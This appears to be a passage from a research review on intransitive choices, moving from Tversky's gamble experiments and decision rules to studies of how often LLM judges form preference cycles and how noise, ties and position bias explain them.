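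An additive difference rule that treats probability and prizes as separate criteria cannot explain it either, since equal probabilities contribute nothing to the sum. Regret theory can, because it multiplies each difference in outcomes by its probability. The tests thus distinguish several rules that can all produce cycles:

| Rule | Priority dominance | Integration | Interaction | Can cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
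| Fixed value for each gamble | no | yes | yes | no |
| Additive difference rule | no | yes | no | yes |
| Regret theory, or majority rule over outcomes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Lexicographic semiorder | yes | no | no | yes |

Most of Birnbaum's students behaved as in the top row. Before collecting the data, he predicted their most common answers with a model that scores each gamble by a weighted average of its prizes, with extra weight on the lower ones.

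Birnbaum used the same model to choose gambles that could count against the semiorder. He acknowledges that these three tests could not have favoured the semiorder over his own model, since even the best result for the semiorder would have been consistent with both. The tests also leave open the possibility that some people use a semiorder. In a replicated test of integration with 266 students, 52 gave the pattern showing integration both times, while 59 gave other patterns that lexicographic semiorders allow. Birnbaum's model can also produce those other patterns if its parameters vary from person to person, so these patterns do not show who, if anyone, used a semiorder.

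### How common cycles are and which rule explains them

A test of transitivity could have favored the semiorder. Birnbaum built new gambles for which the priority heuristic predicts a cycle, including a 70% chance of $100, a 78% chance of $50 and an 85% chance of $25. Of the 266 students, 18 gave the predicted cycle with one set of prizes and nine gave it with a nearly identical set, but nobody gave it with both. In another experiment, 41 of 242 students (17%) gave a predicted cycle when asked once, but these cycles could have been errors, because a model in which everybody had a ranking and made errors fitted the answers.

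Stable cycles seem to be uncommon in choices between gambles, even when researchers design the gambles to produce them. The best estimates are that between 1% and 6% of people cycle stably on Tversky's gambles, and the highest figures come mostly from experiments where people have to judge probabilities from unlabelled discs. Birnbaum and Gutierrez found no clear difference between students and the older, better-educated volunteers they recruited online, or between students who played poker and those who did not. The estimates count people who keep a circular pattern throughout the experiment, so someone who cycled only occasionally could be mistaken for a transitive chooser who makes errors.

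No rule that compares options criterion by criterion explains the choices of most people in these experiments. The lexicographic semiorder fits people's choices poorly even when cycles are ignored. The additive difference rule does better because it lets small advantages add up, but it cannot explain why a probability shared by two gambles affects the choice between them. Regret theory and majority rule over outcomes can explain that, but the cycles they predict have rarely persisted when people were asked the same questions repeatedly. The assumption that people give each gamble a fixed value, but make errors and have some difficulty seeing small differences, explains more of the evidence than any of these rules.

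The additive difference rule may have failed partly because it was tested on gambles. A prize is worth little if the chance of winning it is tiny, so prizes and probabilities have to interact in any sensible evaluation. Intelligence and emotional stability in a college applicant need not interact, so an additive rule could work better for applicants. Tversky's experiment with applicants is closer than his experiment with gambles to judging an answer on several criteria, but it has received much less scrutiny. Regenwetter and colleagues did not reanalyse it, because three choices per pair were too few for their test.

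## How often AI judges cycle, and what noise and position bias explain

Recent studies find that judge models produce cycles in roughly 0% to 5% of sets of three options when they have to pick a winner in every comparison, while random guessing would produce cycles in 25%. Most of the judges' cycles involve close comparisons, where the verdict often depends on which answer the judge reads first.

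It takes little noise to produce rates this low. Suppose a judge has a firm ranking but reverses each verdict by mistake with probability e. Three options form a cycle if the judge errs only on the top option against the bottom one, or if it errs on both of the other pairs but not on that one. The probability of a cycle is therefore

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

A 5% error rate produces cycles in 4.75% of sets, and a 1% error rate produces them in just under 1%. Real errors fall mostly on close pairs, where they cause fewer cycles. If a judge reverses only two neighbours in its ranking, the ranking changes slightly but no cycle forms.

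### Near-ties and forced choices

A reported rate depends heavily on whether the researchers count ties. Xu and colleagues collected the answers of 20 models to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. The judge named the better answer by its label, and the researchers used the probability it gave to each label as the strength of its preference, from 0 to 1. They showed each pair in both orders, twice each, and averaged the results. For four sets of three models, they then counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences violated transitivity:

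| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-4-Turbo, forced | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-3.5-Turbo, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| First large, second small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| First small, second large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The first count for each judge treats any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Each pair can then end in a win, a loss or a tie, which gives 27 combinations for three pairs. Fourteen of them violate transitivity, but only two are cycles. The other 12 involve ties, as in the coffee-cup example. Suppose the judge prefers A to B and B to C, both with a strength of 0.53, and A to C with 0.52. The last result counts as a tie, so the three results violate transitivity. If every preference above 0.5 counts as a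 win, the same numbers give the ranking A, B, C.

This explains most of the gap for the three closely matched models, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and an early version of GPT-4. The 8.45% is 68 instructions and the 2.86% is 23. Any strict cycle in the first count is also counted in the second, so at least 45 of the 68 violations were not cycles.

When the judge must pick a winner, random guessing produces cycles at a fixed rate, and GPT-4-Turbo's rate of 2.86% is about a ninth of that. When ties count, the chance rate depends on how often the judge ties. A judge equally likely to give a win, a loss or a tie would violate transitivity 52% of the time.

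GPT-3.5-Turbo had far more violations than GPT-4-Turbo when ties were counted, but a similar number of forced cycles. On more than 96% of instructions, reversing the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts. Two opposite verdicts average about 0.5, so near-ties were common. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided these near-ties in a consistent way, which would keep forced cycles rare.

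Most violations by newer judges also involve ties. Brocai and Becker tested six small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, on 200 school texts and 200 student essays. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge on both sets of texts. The most common violation was the coffee-cup pattern of two ties and one preference, which appeared in 3.6% to 29.3% of triples. Brocai and Becker also cite the *TrustJudge* study, which traced 85–90% of violations to ties.

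These violations did little harm to the final rankings. Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 78% of pairs of school texts when their order was reversed, and 27% of its triples showed the coffee-cup pattern. But its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano, which changed only 22% of its verdicts. A judge's consistency on pairs that humans had ranked far apart predicted its accuracy much better than its number of violations did.

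### Verdicts that change with the order

Xu and colleagues also tested how far position bias accounts for the violations. They divided the instructions for the three closely matched models according to whether GPT-4-Turbo favoured the same answer in both orders:

| | Instructions | Violations, ties counted | Forced cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict changed with the order | 217 | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
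| At least one verdict changed | 588 | 67 (11.4%) | 22 (3.7%) |

All but one of the 68 violations, and all but one of the 23 forced cycles, occurred where at least one verdict depended on presentation order. Where no verdict did, there was only one case in 217, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%.

Order-dependent verdicts were common enough to account for all the other forced cycles. Across the three pairs of models, 40% of verdicts changed with the order, so at least 191 instructions had two or more such verdicts. If averaging the two orders had made each of these verdicts a coin flip, about a quarter of the 191 instructions, or 48, would have produced a cycle. The actual number was 22, presumably because the averages still reflected some real difference in quality.

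The split does not show that position bias alone was responsible, because position bias and random error are both most likely to change a verdict when the judge has only a weak preference. For GPT-4-Turbo, showing each pair in both orders instead of one random order reduced violations by 17% to 44%, depending on the set of models. The reduction was smallest for the closely matched set, where the judge remained undecided on many pairs even with the effect of position averaged out.

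Averaging over many instructions removes much of this noise. When Xu and colleagues made a single call for each comparison, with the order chosen at random, the overall results contained a cycle: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The cycle disappeared when they used both orders and made two calls per order, as expected if noise had caused it.

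Xu and colleagues still argue that position bias is not the only cause. They think the judge also applies hidden criteria, which can produce rock-paper-scissors cycles when answers are similar in quality. They point to transitivity violations on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed no verdict, although for the closely matched models this evidence comes from a single instruction. They also note that violations fell slightly when the judge received a checklist.

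But criteria could also cause cycles in the second group. In the earlier example with squared differences in correctness, the judge prefers Y to X and Z to Y by 0.5 each, and X to Z by 1. If it also adds 0.6 for whichever answer comes first, its verdicts on X and Y and on Y and Z change with the order, which puts the instruction in the second group. Averaging the two orders cancels the bonus and leaves the cycle. Some of the 22 forced cycles could be of this kind, so criteria could explain as many as all 23 cycles, or 2.9% of instructions. The split gives no evidence that they explain more than one.

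Position bias alone does not easily explain what happened when GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The number of instructions with no order-dependent verdict rose from 217 to 301, but violations rose from 68 to 153 and forced cycles from 23 to 47. Again, all but one occurred where some verdict had changed with the order. This is probably because a judge picks an answer with near certainty after arguing for it. If it argues for different answers in the two orders, the average is close to 0.5, where a tiny difference decides the forced verdict. Reasoning could therefore reduce the number of changed verdicts but make each of them noisier.

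Many other judges are just as sensitive to order. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. Across Brocai and Becker's judges, the share of transitivity violations correlated at 0.93 with the share of order-dependent verdicts.

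*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) shows how strongly order effects depend on confidence. JEV, a model the paper compares with language models, judged 27,367 pairs of statements in both orders without a tie. Reversing the order changed 37% of the verdicts that JEV had given a probability below 50%, but none of the 12,103 that it had given a probability above 95%. The least confident fifth of the verdicts accounted for about five-sixths of the changes.

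JEV also compared every pair among 80 responses, and its verdicts formed a cycle in 639 of the 82,160 sets of three (0.8%). Weak stochastic transitivity held in 98% of the cases checked, but strong stochastic transitivity, which should hold if verdicts come from a single noisy score, held in only 80%. Imprecise estimates may explain some of the failures. So could a mixture of orderings, the model that Chawla and colleagues prefer for language models.

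### Cycles within a single criterion

If cycles came mainly from weighing several criteria, they should become rare when the judge considers only one. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) provides relevant data, although the study was not designed to test this. It used 30 news articles from SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, and eight summaries of each article. Four judge models compared every pair of summaries three times on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Each prompt asked which summary was better on just one of these criteria.

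On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were circular, depending on the judge and the criterion. These rates are as high as GPT-4-Turbo's on overall quality, where forced cycles ranged from 0.25% to 2.86%. Neither weighing coherence against fluency nor a threshold on coherence by itself can explain a cycle in judgments of coherence alone. A judge might still break coherence into parts, such as the order of ideas and the links between sentences, or let other qualities influence its verdict, but noise is a simpler explanation. Position bias may also have contributed, since Gupta and Kumar don't describe reversing the order of the options.

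Gupta and Kumar put more emphasis on the share of articles with at least one cycle, which ranged from 33% to 67%. They present this as a problem that the low averages hide. Much of the contrast arises because each article has eight summaries, which form 56 sets of three. If 0.8% of these sets were circular at random, 36% of articles would contain a cycle. Llama 3.1 70B had that average rate on coherence, and 33% of the articles it judged contained a cycle.

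Other judges' cycles were more concentrated. On coherence, an average of 4.1% of Mistral Small's sets of three summaries were circular. If cycles were independent, 90% of articles would have at least one, but only half did. Cycles tend to cluster because one reversed verdict can create several, up to six among eight summaries. In Mistral Small's worst article for coherence, 17 of the 56 sets were circular, out of a possible 20, so its verdicts there were no more consistent than coin flips, which would average 14.

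The authors' cycle rates vary more by judge than by criterion. Averaged over the four criteria, the rate runs from 1.6% for Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5% for Mistral Small. Averaged over the four judges, it runs from 2.1% for relevance to 2.9% for fluency. These rates do not support the authors' conclusion that reliability depends more on the criterion than on the judge. They base that conclusion mainly on a separate analysis of pointwise scores. Fluency's higher average rate is consistent with close calls causing cycles, since nearly all the summaries are fluent.

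Gupta and Kumar also repaired the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. Compared with counting wins, this brought the ranking closer to the human one for one judge, moved it further away for another and made no difference for the other two. They interpret this as a sign that the cycles are scattered noise. But the test was too coarse to show much, because each change in agreement came from only one pair of the eight systems.

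### Judgments that weigh many criteria

The triage study by Pokharel and colleagues used much more complicated comparisons. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters decided which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients needed treatment first. The household records contained answers to between 35 and 54 questions, and the patient records included vital signs, symptoms and medication. The researchers had the models compare about 40% of the possible pairs in groups of 325 to 698 people, and presented each pair in one order, chosen at random.

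They report a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 for a judge with no cycles and 0 for a judge with as many as possible. It ranged from about 0.79 to 0.93, so between 1.8% and 5.2% of triples were circular. This share is only slightly higher than the range for single criteria on SummEval, although the triage judges were much smaller models. The triage judges also sometimes stated one decision and then argued for the opposite, so the researchers used another language model to work out which decision to record.

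Pokharel and colleagues argue that these errors do not behave like noise on close calls, because the share of circular triples stayed roughly constant as their list grew. This does not count against noise, because the constant share follows from how they made the shorter lists. They drew people at random from the full group, and a random sample has the same expected share of circular triples as the full group, whatever causes the cycles. In a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced options, the share falls towards zero because the list grows by adding better and worse options at the ends, so longer lists have a larger share of easy pairs.

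Brocai and Becker had the same six models judge two sets of texts, which allows a closer comparison between one criterion and several. For the school texts, the prompt asked only which was easier for students to understand. For the essays, it listed five things to weigh together, including evidence, organisation and grammar. Violations of all kinds averaged 11.2% of triples for the school texts and 12.6% for the essays, and there were no strict cycles in either set. The small difference could come from the texts as easily as from the number of criteria. The absence of strict cycles is limited evidence, because a cycle counted only if all three verdicts stayed the same whichever text came first. That rule would exclude a cycle like the one with the 0.6 bonus.

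### Whether ambiguous training data is to blame

Close calls could also cause trouble earlier, when developers train a judge on verdicts about them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tested this by removing such verdicts from the training data. Qwen2.5-Max, a large model, compared the answers of 14 models to AlpacaEval instructions. When its verdicts on a group of answers were tangled in cycles, the researchers ranked the answers by their number of wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with this ranking. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on either the full data or the roughly 80% that remained, and tested it on answers from seven other models:

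| Judge | Share of answers caught in cycles or related violations |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on the full data | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on the filtered data | 50.5% |

These figures are much higher than those in other studies because they count answers instead of sets of three. An answer counts if a chain of preferences or ties leads from it through other answers and back to it. Verdicts that change with the order in which the two answers are shown are treated as ties, and groups in which every pair ties are excluded. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that its verdict on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers changes with the order. All seven answers are then in such a chain, so the measure is 100%, even though the judge has no strict cycle.

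The filtering clearly helped. Removing a random 20% of the data made little difference, so the improvement did not come simply from training on fewer examples. In the published version of the paper, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute cyclic preferences "largely" to low-quality data containing ambiguous pairs, but the experiment does not support so broad a claim. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the full set, including the ambiguous pairs, reduced its violations. After training on the filtered data, half the answers were still involved in violations. Poor data may have limited the improvement, but it cannot have caused the violations that were there before the training.

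The discarded verdicts seem to have been close calls. Agreement among human annotators was 34.4% on the discarded data and 52.6% on the rest. Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts on such pairs are likely to be noisy, and a model trained on them learns the noise as if it were a real preference. The training-data explanation is therefore a version of the noise explanation, except that the errors occur earlier, in the verdicts used for training.

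Yu and colleagues also suggest two ways a judge could form a cycle without bad data, but they tested neither. The judge may miss small differences, or it may decide by majority rule across criteria such as rigour, vividness and richness.

### Cycles that appear in both orders

None of these studies of judge models covers the most capable models of late 2026. Brocai and Becker tested small versions of GPT-5.4 built for speed and low cost. Larger models may make fewer errors on easy pairs, but developers will also ask them to compare answers that are harder to tell apart.

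*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) contains a possible example of a more stable cycle. It asked GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama 4 to choose between situations that violated different moral principles, such as authority or fairness. It presented the situations in both orders and checked whether each model's choices fitted a ranking of the principles. For the most severe violations, the choices of GPT-5.2 and Gemini fitted a ranking. Llama 4's choices did not in either order, and its choices among one set of three principles were intransitive in both.

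When the same set of options cycles in both presentation orders, position bias can be ruled out as the whole explanation only if the cycle runs in the same direction both times. Suppose a judge always picks the first option, and the prompts show A before B, B before C, and C before A. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the researchers reverse the order in every prompt, it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, which is a cycle in the opposite direction.

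## Tests of whether AI cycles come from comparing criterion by criterion

There is little evidence so far that language models form cycles because they compare options criterion by criterion. Models make choices that a single noisy score cannot explain, but this happens even when only one criterion matters. A weighted sum, which cannot cycle, fit models' choices between options with several known qualities much better than majority rule did. No experiment has yet tested these rules on written answers where each rule predicts something different.

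### Tversky's gambles and the Llama models

Song and colleagues tested ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on gambles that psychologists had designed for people, using Tversky's three sets and two sets from a later experiment. The models chose between every pair of gambles in each set, with the chances and prizes written in six formats. In each format, each model chose 20 times per pair, using ten random seeds for each of the two orders. Each of Tversky's participants also chose 20 times per pair. The models made 60,000 choices in total.

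For each combination of model, gamble set and format, the researchers tested whether transitive choice rates explained the answers better than unrestricted rates. They ran one test for weak stochastic transitivity and another for a mixture of orderings, for a total of 600 tests. They counted a violation if the answers were more than about three times as probable without the transitive restriction. Eleven tests met that standard, all involving versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions. Seven of the 11 involved Llama 3 8B Instruct.

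Only one of the 11 violated weak stochastic transitivity, and so gave substantial evidence of a circular majority. The other ten violated the mixture, which a model with one fixed ranking can also do if it errs more often on some pairs than on others, as in the earlier example with rates of 90%, 90% and 70%. Tversky's original set, on which his participants seemed to cycle, produced just one violation. The format of the question may have mattered more than the gambles, since six of the violations occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

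One of the five sets does not match Tversky's original. In his second set, the chances of winning were 8/24, 10/24, 12/24, 14/24 and 16/24, but in the table that Song and colleagues published, the last two are 10/24 and 11/24. With those values, the third gamble, a 12/24 chance of $4.50, has both a better chance and a larger prize than either of the last two. Three of the 11 violations came from this set. If the table shows what the models saw, these three do not replicate Tversky's test.

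The small number of violations is also weaker evidence of consistent preferences than it appears. Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders before testing, so a model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble half the time. Rates of one half fit a mixture of rankings well, so the test would strongly support a mixture even though the model had ignored the gambles. The base models, which Meta had not fine-tuned, consistently fitted the mixture best, but so would models that answered at random or by position.

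These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they had to answer with a single token, the small unit of text a language model produces at each step. Song and colleagues imposed this limit because some base models otherwise rambled, choosing one gamble, then the other, then neither. The limit also left no room for reasoning. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites tests by Tak and colleagues in which models that used extra reasoning tokens complied substantially better with a set of axioms that includes transitivity. But in the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo produced about twice as many forced cycles when it wrote out its reasoning first. A newer judge might therefore do better or worse on these gambles.

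The experiment tested transitivity, and it provides little evidence about lexicographic semiorders. Song and colleagues did not report whether the violations ran in the direction Tversky predicted. The models were also given the chances as numbers, and few people cycle on these gambles when they see numbers instead of discs.

### Switching criteria between comparisons

A judge that uses several criteria might consider only correctness in one comparison and only clarity in the next. Each criterion on its own ranks the options, so if the judge picks the criterion at random, regardless of the options, its choices follow a mixture of orderings. Majority rule, lexicographic semiorders and additive difference rules instead apply one procedure to all the criteria in each comparison and, apart from errors, give the same verdict whenever the same two options are compared.

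Repeated choices can distinguish a judge that follows majority rule across the criteria from one that picks a single criterion at random for each choice. The earlier options P, Q and R have scores of (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3), so majority rule prefers P to R, R to Q and Q to P. A judge that always follows majority rule shows each of these preferences 100% of the time, so the three rates add up to 3. Each criterion alone agrees with exactly two of the three preferences, so for a judge that picks one criterion at random, the rates add up to exactly 2, however often it uses each criterion. If it uses all three equally often, each rate is 67%, so its more frequent choices still form a cycle.

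Correctness ranks answers X, Y and Z in that order, and clarity ranks them in reverse. A judge that switches randomly between these two criteria cannot produce a circular majority. If it uses clarity 60% of the time, for example, it prefers Z to Y, Y to X, and Z to X in 60% of comparisons of each pair. A lexicographic semiorder with a suitable threshold always produces a cycle, preferring Z to Y, Y to X, and X to Z.

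The distinction disappears if the options determine which criterion the judge uses. Suppose a judge compares two answers on correctness, unless they are about equally correct, in which case it compares them on clarity. It switches criteria between comparisons, but its choices follow a lexicographic semiorder, and it cycles on X, Y and Z without any randomness. This judge is not a mixture of orderings, because a mixture requires the chance of using each criterion to be the same for every pair.

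As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out, a model gives every token a numerical score within a single prompt, so the options in that prompt always have a transitive order. A cycle can arise only across prompts, when an option's score changes with the rest of the text. A cycle therefore shows that something changed between prompts, but that could be the weight of a criterion, the position of an answer or the model's guess about a fact.

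### City populations and a mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues looked for inconsistencies on tasks that differ in how many criteria they involve. Seven open-weight models, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, compared every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks:

- **City populations:** which of two US cities has more people.
- **Half-lives:** which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.
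- **Jokes:** which of two jokes is funnier.
- **Moral dilemmas:** which of two people a runaway car should hit, given details such as age, profession and whether they are crossing legally.

The researchers gave each model every pair in both orders and in four wordings, with random letters as labels, and repeated each version several times. To test strong stochastic transitivity, they measured how far, in each set of three items, the top item's win rate over the bottom one fell short of the larger of the other two rates. They compared the average shortfall with what sampling error would produce if each win rate depended only on the gap between the two items' overall win rates. The shortfall was larger than expected for almost every model and task. It remained larger when they analysed each wording and each order separately, so position bias and changes of wording cannot fully explain it.

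The results for cities matter most here because comparing two populations involves a single criterion, yet all seven models still had larger shortfalls than expected. Averaged over the models in the separate analyses, the excess was about 2.3 percentage points for populations, 4.1 for half-lives (six models only), 2.7 for jokes and 6.3 for moral dilemmas. Moral dilemmas, which involve the most obvious conflict between criteria, had the largest excess. But half-lives, which involve one criterion and difficult facts, had a larger excess than jokes. The pattern fits uncertainty about the answer at least as well as the number of criteria.

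The errors of DeepSeek-R1 14B on Denver suggest that the model had conflicting beliefs about the city's population. This explanation is simpler than hidden criteria, which could arise if a model unsure of a city's population relied on hints such as how famous the city is. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but the researchers' analysis suggests that the model usually ranked it 41st of the 50 cities and sometimes third, nearly level with New York. Sets of three that included Denver violated the strong condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all sets.

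A model can also violate the strong condition without its preferences forming a cycle. Suppose it knows that city B is larger than city C but has only a vague idea of the size of city A, which it guesses afresh each time. It might choose A over B in 63% of trials, A over C in 75%, and B over C in nearly all of them. This violates the strong condition because the model chooses A over C less often than B over C, yet the majority choices still rank the cities A, B, C. The test rules out only a single set of scores that are equally noisy for every item, so it does not establish Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no single ordering can explain their results. A model could fail the test just by knowing more about some items than others.

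Some of the inconsistencies were true cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. These people differ in age, sex and profession, so comparing them criterion by criterion could produce the cycle. Chawla and colleagues mention comparison on several dimensions as a possible explanation but develop and test only the mixture.

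Their version of the mixture combines up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores. On each trial, the judge draws one set at random and either chooses by those scores, with the usual noise, or flips a coin. The researchers tested it by hiding all the choices for a fifth of the pairs, fitting the mixture to the rest and predicting the hidden choices. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single set of scores did. It improved predictions most for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and little or not at all for populations and jokes.

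The researchers attribute the small gains on populations and jokes to models having close to a single ordering on those tasks. Their own estimates contradict this for many models. On populations, four of the seven needed the equivalent of two to five orderings, and on jokes, five of the seven needed more than one. A more serious problem for the mixture as a general explanation is that it sometimes had only one ordering where a single ordering cannot explain the model's choices. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put essentially all its weight on one ordering, although the choices had failed the test for a single noisy score. Gemma 4 31B, for example, had one ordering on moral dilemmas, half-lives and populations, and violated the strong condition on all three.

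Even if the mixture predicted better, that would not settle whether the cycles come from comparing criterion by criterion, because the mixture was tested only against single sets of scores. With five scores per item, it could partly reproduce the choices of a judge that follows some other rule, though not a firm cycle, whose rates sum to more than the mixture's limit of 2.

### Moral values, one set at a time

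*Do large language models rank moral values?* found much less support for mixtures. Five models compared short descriptions of wrongdoing, two at a time, and chose the worse one. The descriptions came in six sets, from the most severe violations to the mildest. Each set had seven descriptions, one for each moral principle, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats (physical care) or an ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). Each model judged every set in two presentation orders, which gave 60 groups of choices. The researchers tested each group separately.

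The models answered with the number 1 or 2, and the researchers read the probability of each number directly. These choice rates therefore contain no sampling error. The results were:

| Pattern of choice rates | Sets that fitted it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

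Thirty-six sets is far more than chance would produce, since a model that flipped a coin for each of the 21 pairs in a set would form a ranking only 0.24% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model. Its choices fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and it accounted for six of the eight decisive sets. The other 24 sets all violated weak stochastic transitivity at least once, but the test allowed no margin for near-ties, so a preference of 50.1% counted as much as one of 99%.

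Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, so some of the 36 rankings may have had little to do with morality.

Grok's ranking almost completely reversed on the fourth most severe set. Position bias can create a ranking as well as a cycle. If the prompts always put the principles in the same relative order, a model that always picked the first description would fit one ranking perfectly, and it would fit the opposite ranking if that order were reversed.

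The researchers also averaged each model's rates over its 12 sets, as many evaluations do. For four of the five models, the averages fitted a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, and also fitted a mixture. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. Gemini's average fitted a mixture although none of its 12 sets did. Averaging pulls extreme rates towards the middle, where the limits on a mixture are easier to satisfy, so it can make a mixture appear to fit when the individual sets don't fit one. If every set does fit a mixture, the average will too.

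### Why the two studies may disagree

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the mixture predicts choices better than a single set of scores. The moral-values study tested whether the mixture fits the rates exactly, so even a small excess over one of its limits counted as a failure. A mixture can therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

Pooling may also have contributed. Chawla and colleagues combined both orders and all four wordings when they fitted the mixture, but separated them when they tested the strong condition. When the orders are pooled, a model whose ranking changes with the order would look like a judge that draws a ranking at random. The moral-values study kept the orders separate.

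The two studies also collected answers differently. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete answers, and their reasoning models could think before choosing. A model that follows a different line of argument on each run might well apply a different ranking too. The moral-values study turned reasoning off and read the first token, which does not always match the answer a model gives when it can elaborate. No model appeared in both studies, so the available results cannot separate these explanations. A simple first step would be to apply both tests to the same choices.

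Neither study shows whether comparing criterion by criterion caused the cycles. The descriptions in the moral-values study differed in the principle they violated and also in severity, by up to about one point on a five-point scale. A model could have traded severity against principle, but the researchers did not measure how the models scored each description on either.

### Which rules predict models' choices

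Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used options with known scores, which allows a direct comparison of rules. Four models, each with more and with less reasoning, chose between two drugs, two policies or two software options. The prompt rated each option low, medium or high on four qualities. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one quality. The researchers fitted weights to each model's choices on 400 pairs and then predicted its choices on 100 new ones:

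| Rule | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with weights fitted to each model | 80.4% |
| Sum with equal weights | 69.2% |
| Majority rule over criteria | 63.4% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to majority rule, which has no weights to fit and often produces a tie. Freedman and Toni broke ties by choosing the option labelled A, which would be right about half the time. If they drew the ratings evenly, about 36% of the pairs were ties, and majority rule was right on roughly 71% of the others, which is better than its 63.4% on all pairs but still unimpressive.

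Other rules could explain little that the weighted sum did not. A model's answers to two different versions of the same problem agreed 73% of the time, so a rule that ignores the order of presentation could match at most about 84% of the answers.

Two more flexible versions barely improved on the weighted sum. One let a gap of two levels count for more or less than twice a gap of one level, as an additive difference rule would allow, and was 80.5% accurate. The other gave each combination of gaps its own choice rate, which could in principle capture majority rule or a lexicographic semiorder, and was 80.6% accurate. But with only 400 training pairs, it had little or no data on many of the 464 possible combinations, and it relied on the additive version for those.

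These results make it unlikely that the models mainly followed majority rule or gave large gaps greatly disproportionate weight. The models may still have cycled occasionally, which Freedman and Toni did not check. On X, Y and Z, a lexicographic semiorder that cycles can agree with a weighted sum on two of the three pairs. The two rules may disagree on only a few pairs in a random collection, so a model could cycle reliably on certain sets of three options even if the difference in overall accuracy is small.

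Asking a model which criterion it used is a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. When asked which quality mattered most to each choice, the models named the one with the largest fitted contribution only 61% of the time. In 314 cases where the two differed, the researchers removed each quality from the prompt in turn. Removing the quality with the largest fitted contribution changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the quality the model had named. If a judge says it chose Y for clarity and X for correctness, that is therefore weak evidence that it switched criteria.

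### Whether context changes the weights

A weighted sum can still produce cycles if the weights change from one comparison to the next. Suppose the weight on correctness is fixed at 1. The judge then ranks the answers Z, Y, X if its weight on clarity is above 0.5, and X, Y, Z if it is below. If the clarity weight is above 0.5 when the judge compares X with Y and Y with Z, but below 0.5 when it compares X with Z, the judge prefers Z to Y, Y to X, and X to Z, which is a cycle.

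Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested whether context changes the weights models give to quality and price in the way a theory of human choice predicts. According to the theory, a cue for pleasure makes people care more about quality and less about price. Twelve models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product. Some prompts suggested shopping for pleasure, such as browsing a specialist page with staff picks, and others suggested a practical purchase, such as browsing a marketplace sorted by price.

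All 12 models chose the premium version more often after a cue for pleasure than after a practical cue, on average more than twice as often. For ten of the models, Sun and colleagues varied prices and quality to estimate the weight each had in the choice. Both weights moved in the predicted direction in 26% of the combinations of model and cue, both moved in the opposite direction in 12%, and only one moved as predicted in the remaining 62%. If each weight had moved up or down at random, both would have matched the prediction 25% of the time. The cues affected the choices, but the models did not reliably reweight price and quality as the theory says people do.

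Sun and colleagues changed the context around a pair of products. If the context is the same for every comparison, it may change the ranking without creating a cycle. A stable cycle requires the options themselves to change a judge's weights, and the experiment leaves open whether they do.

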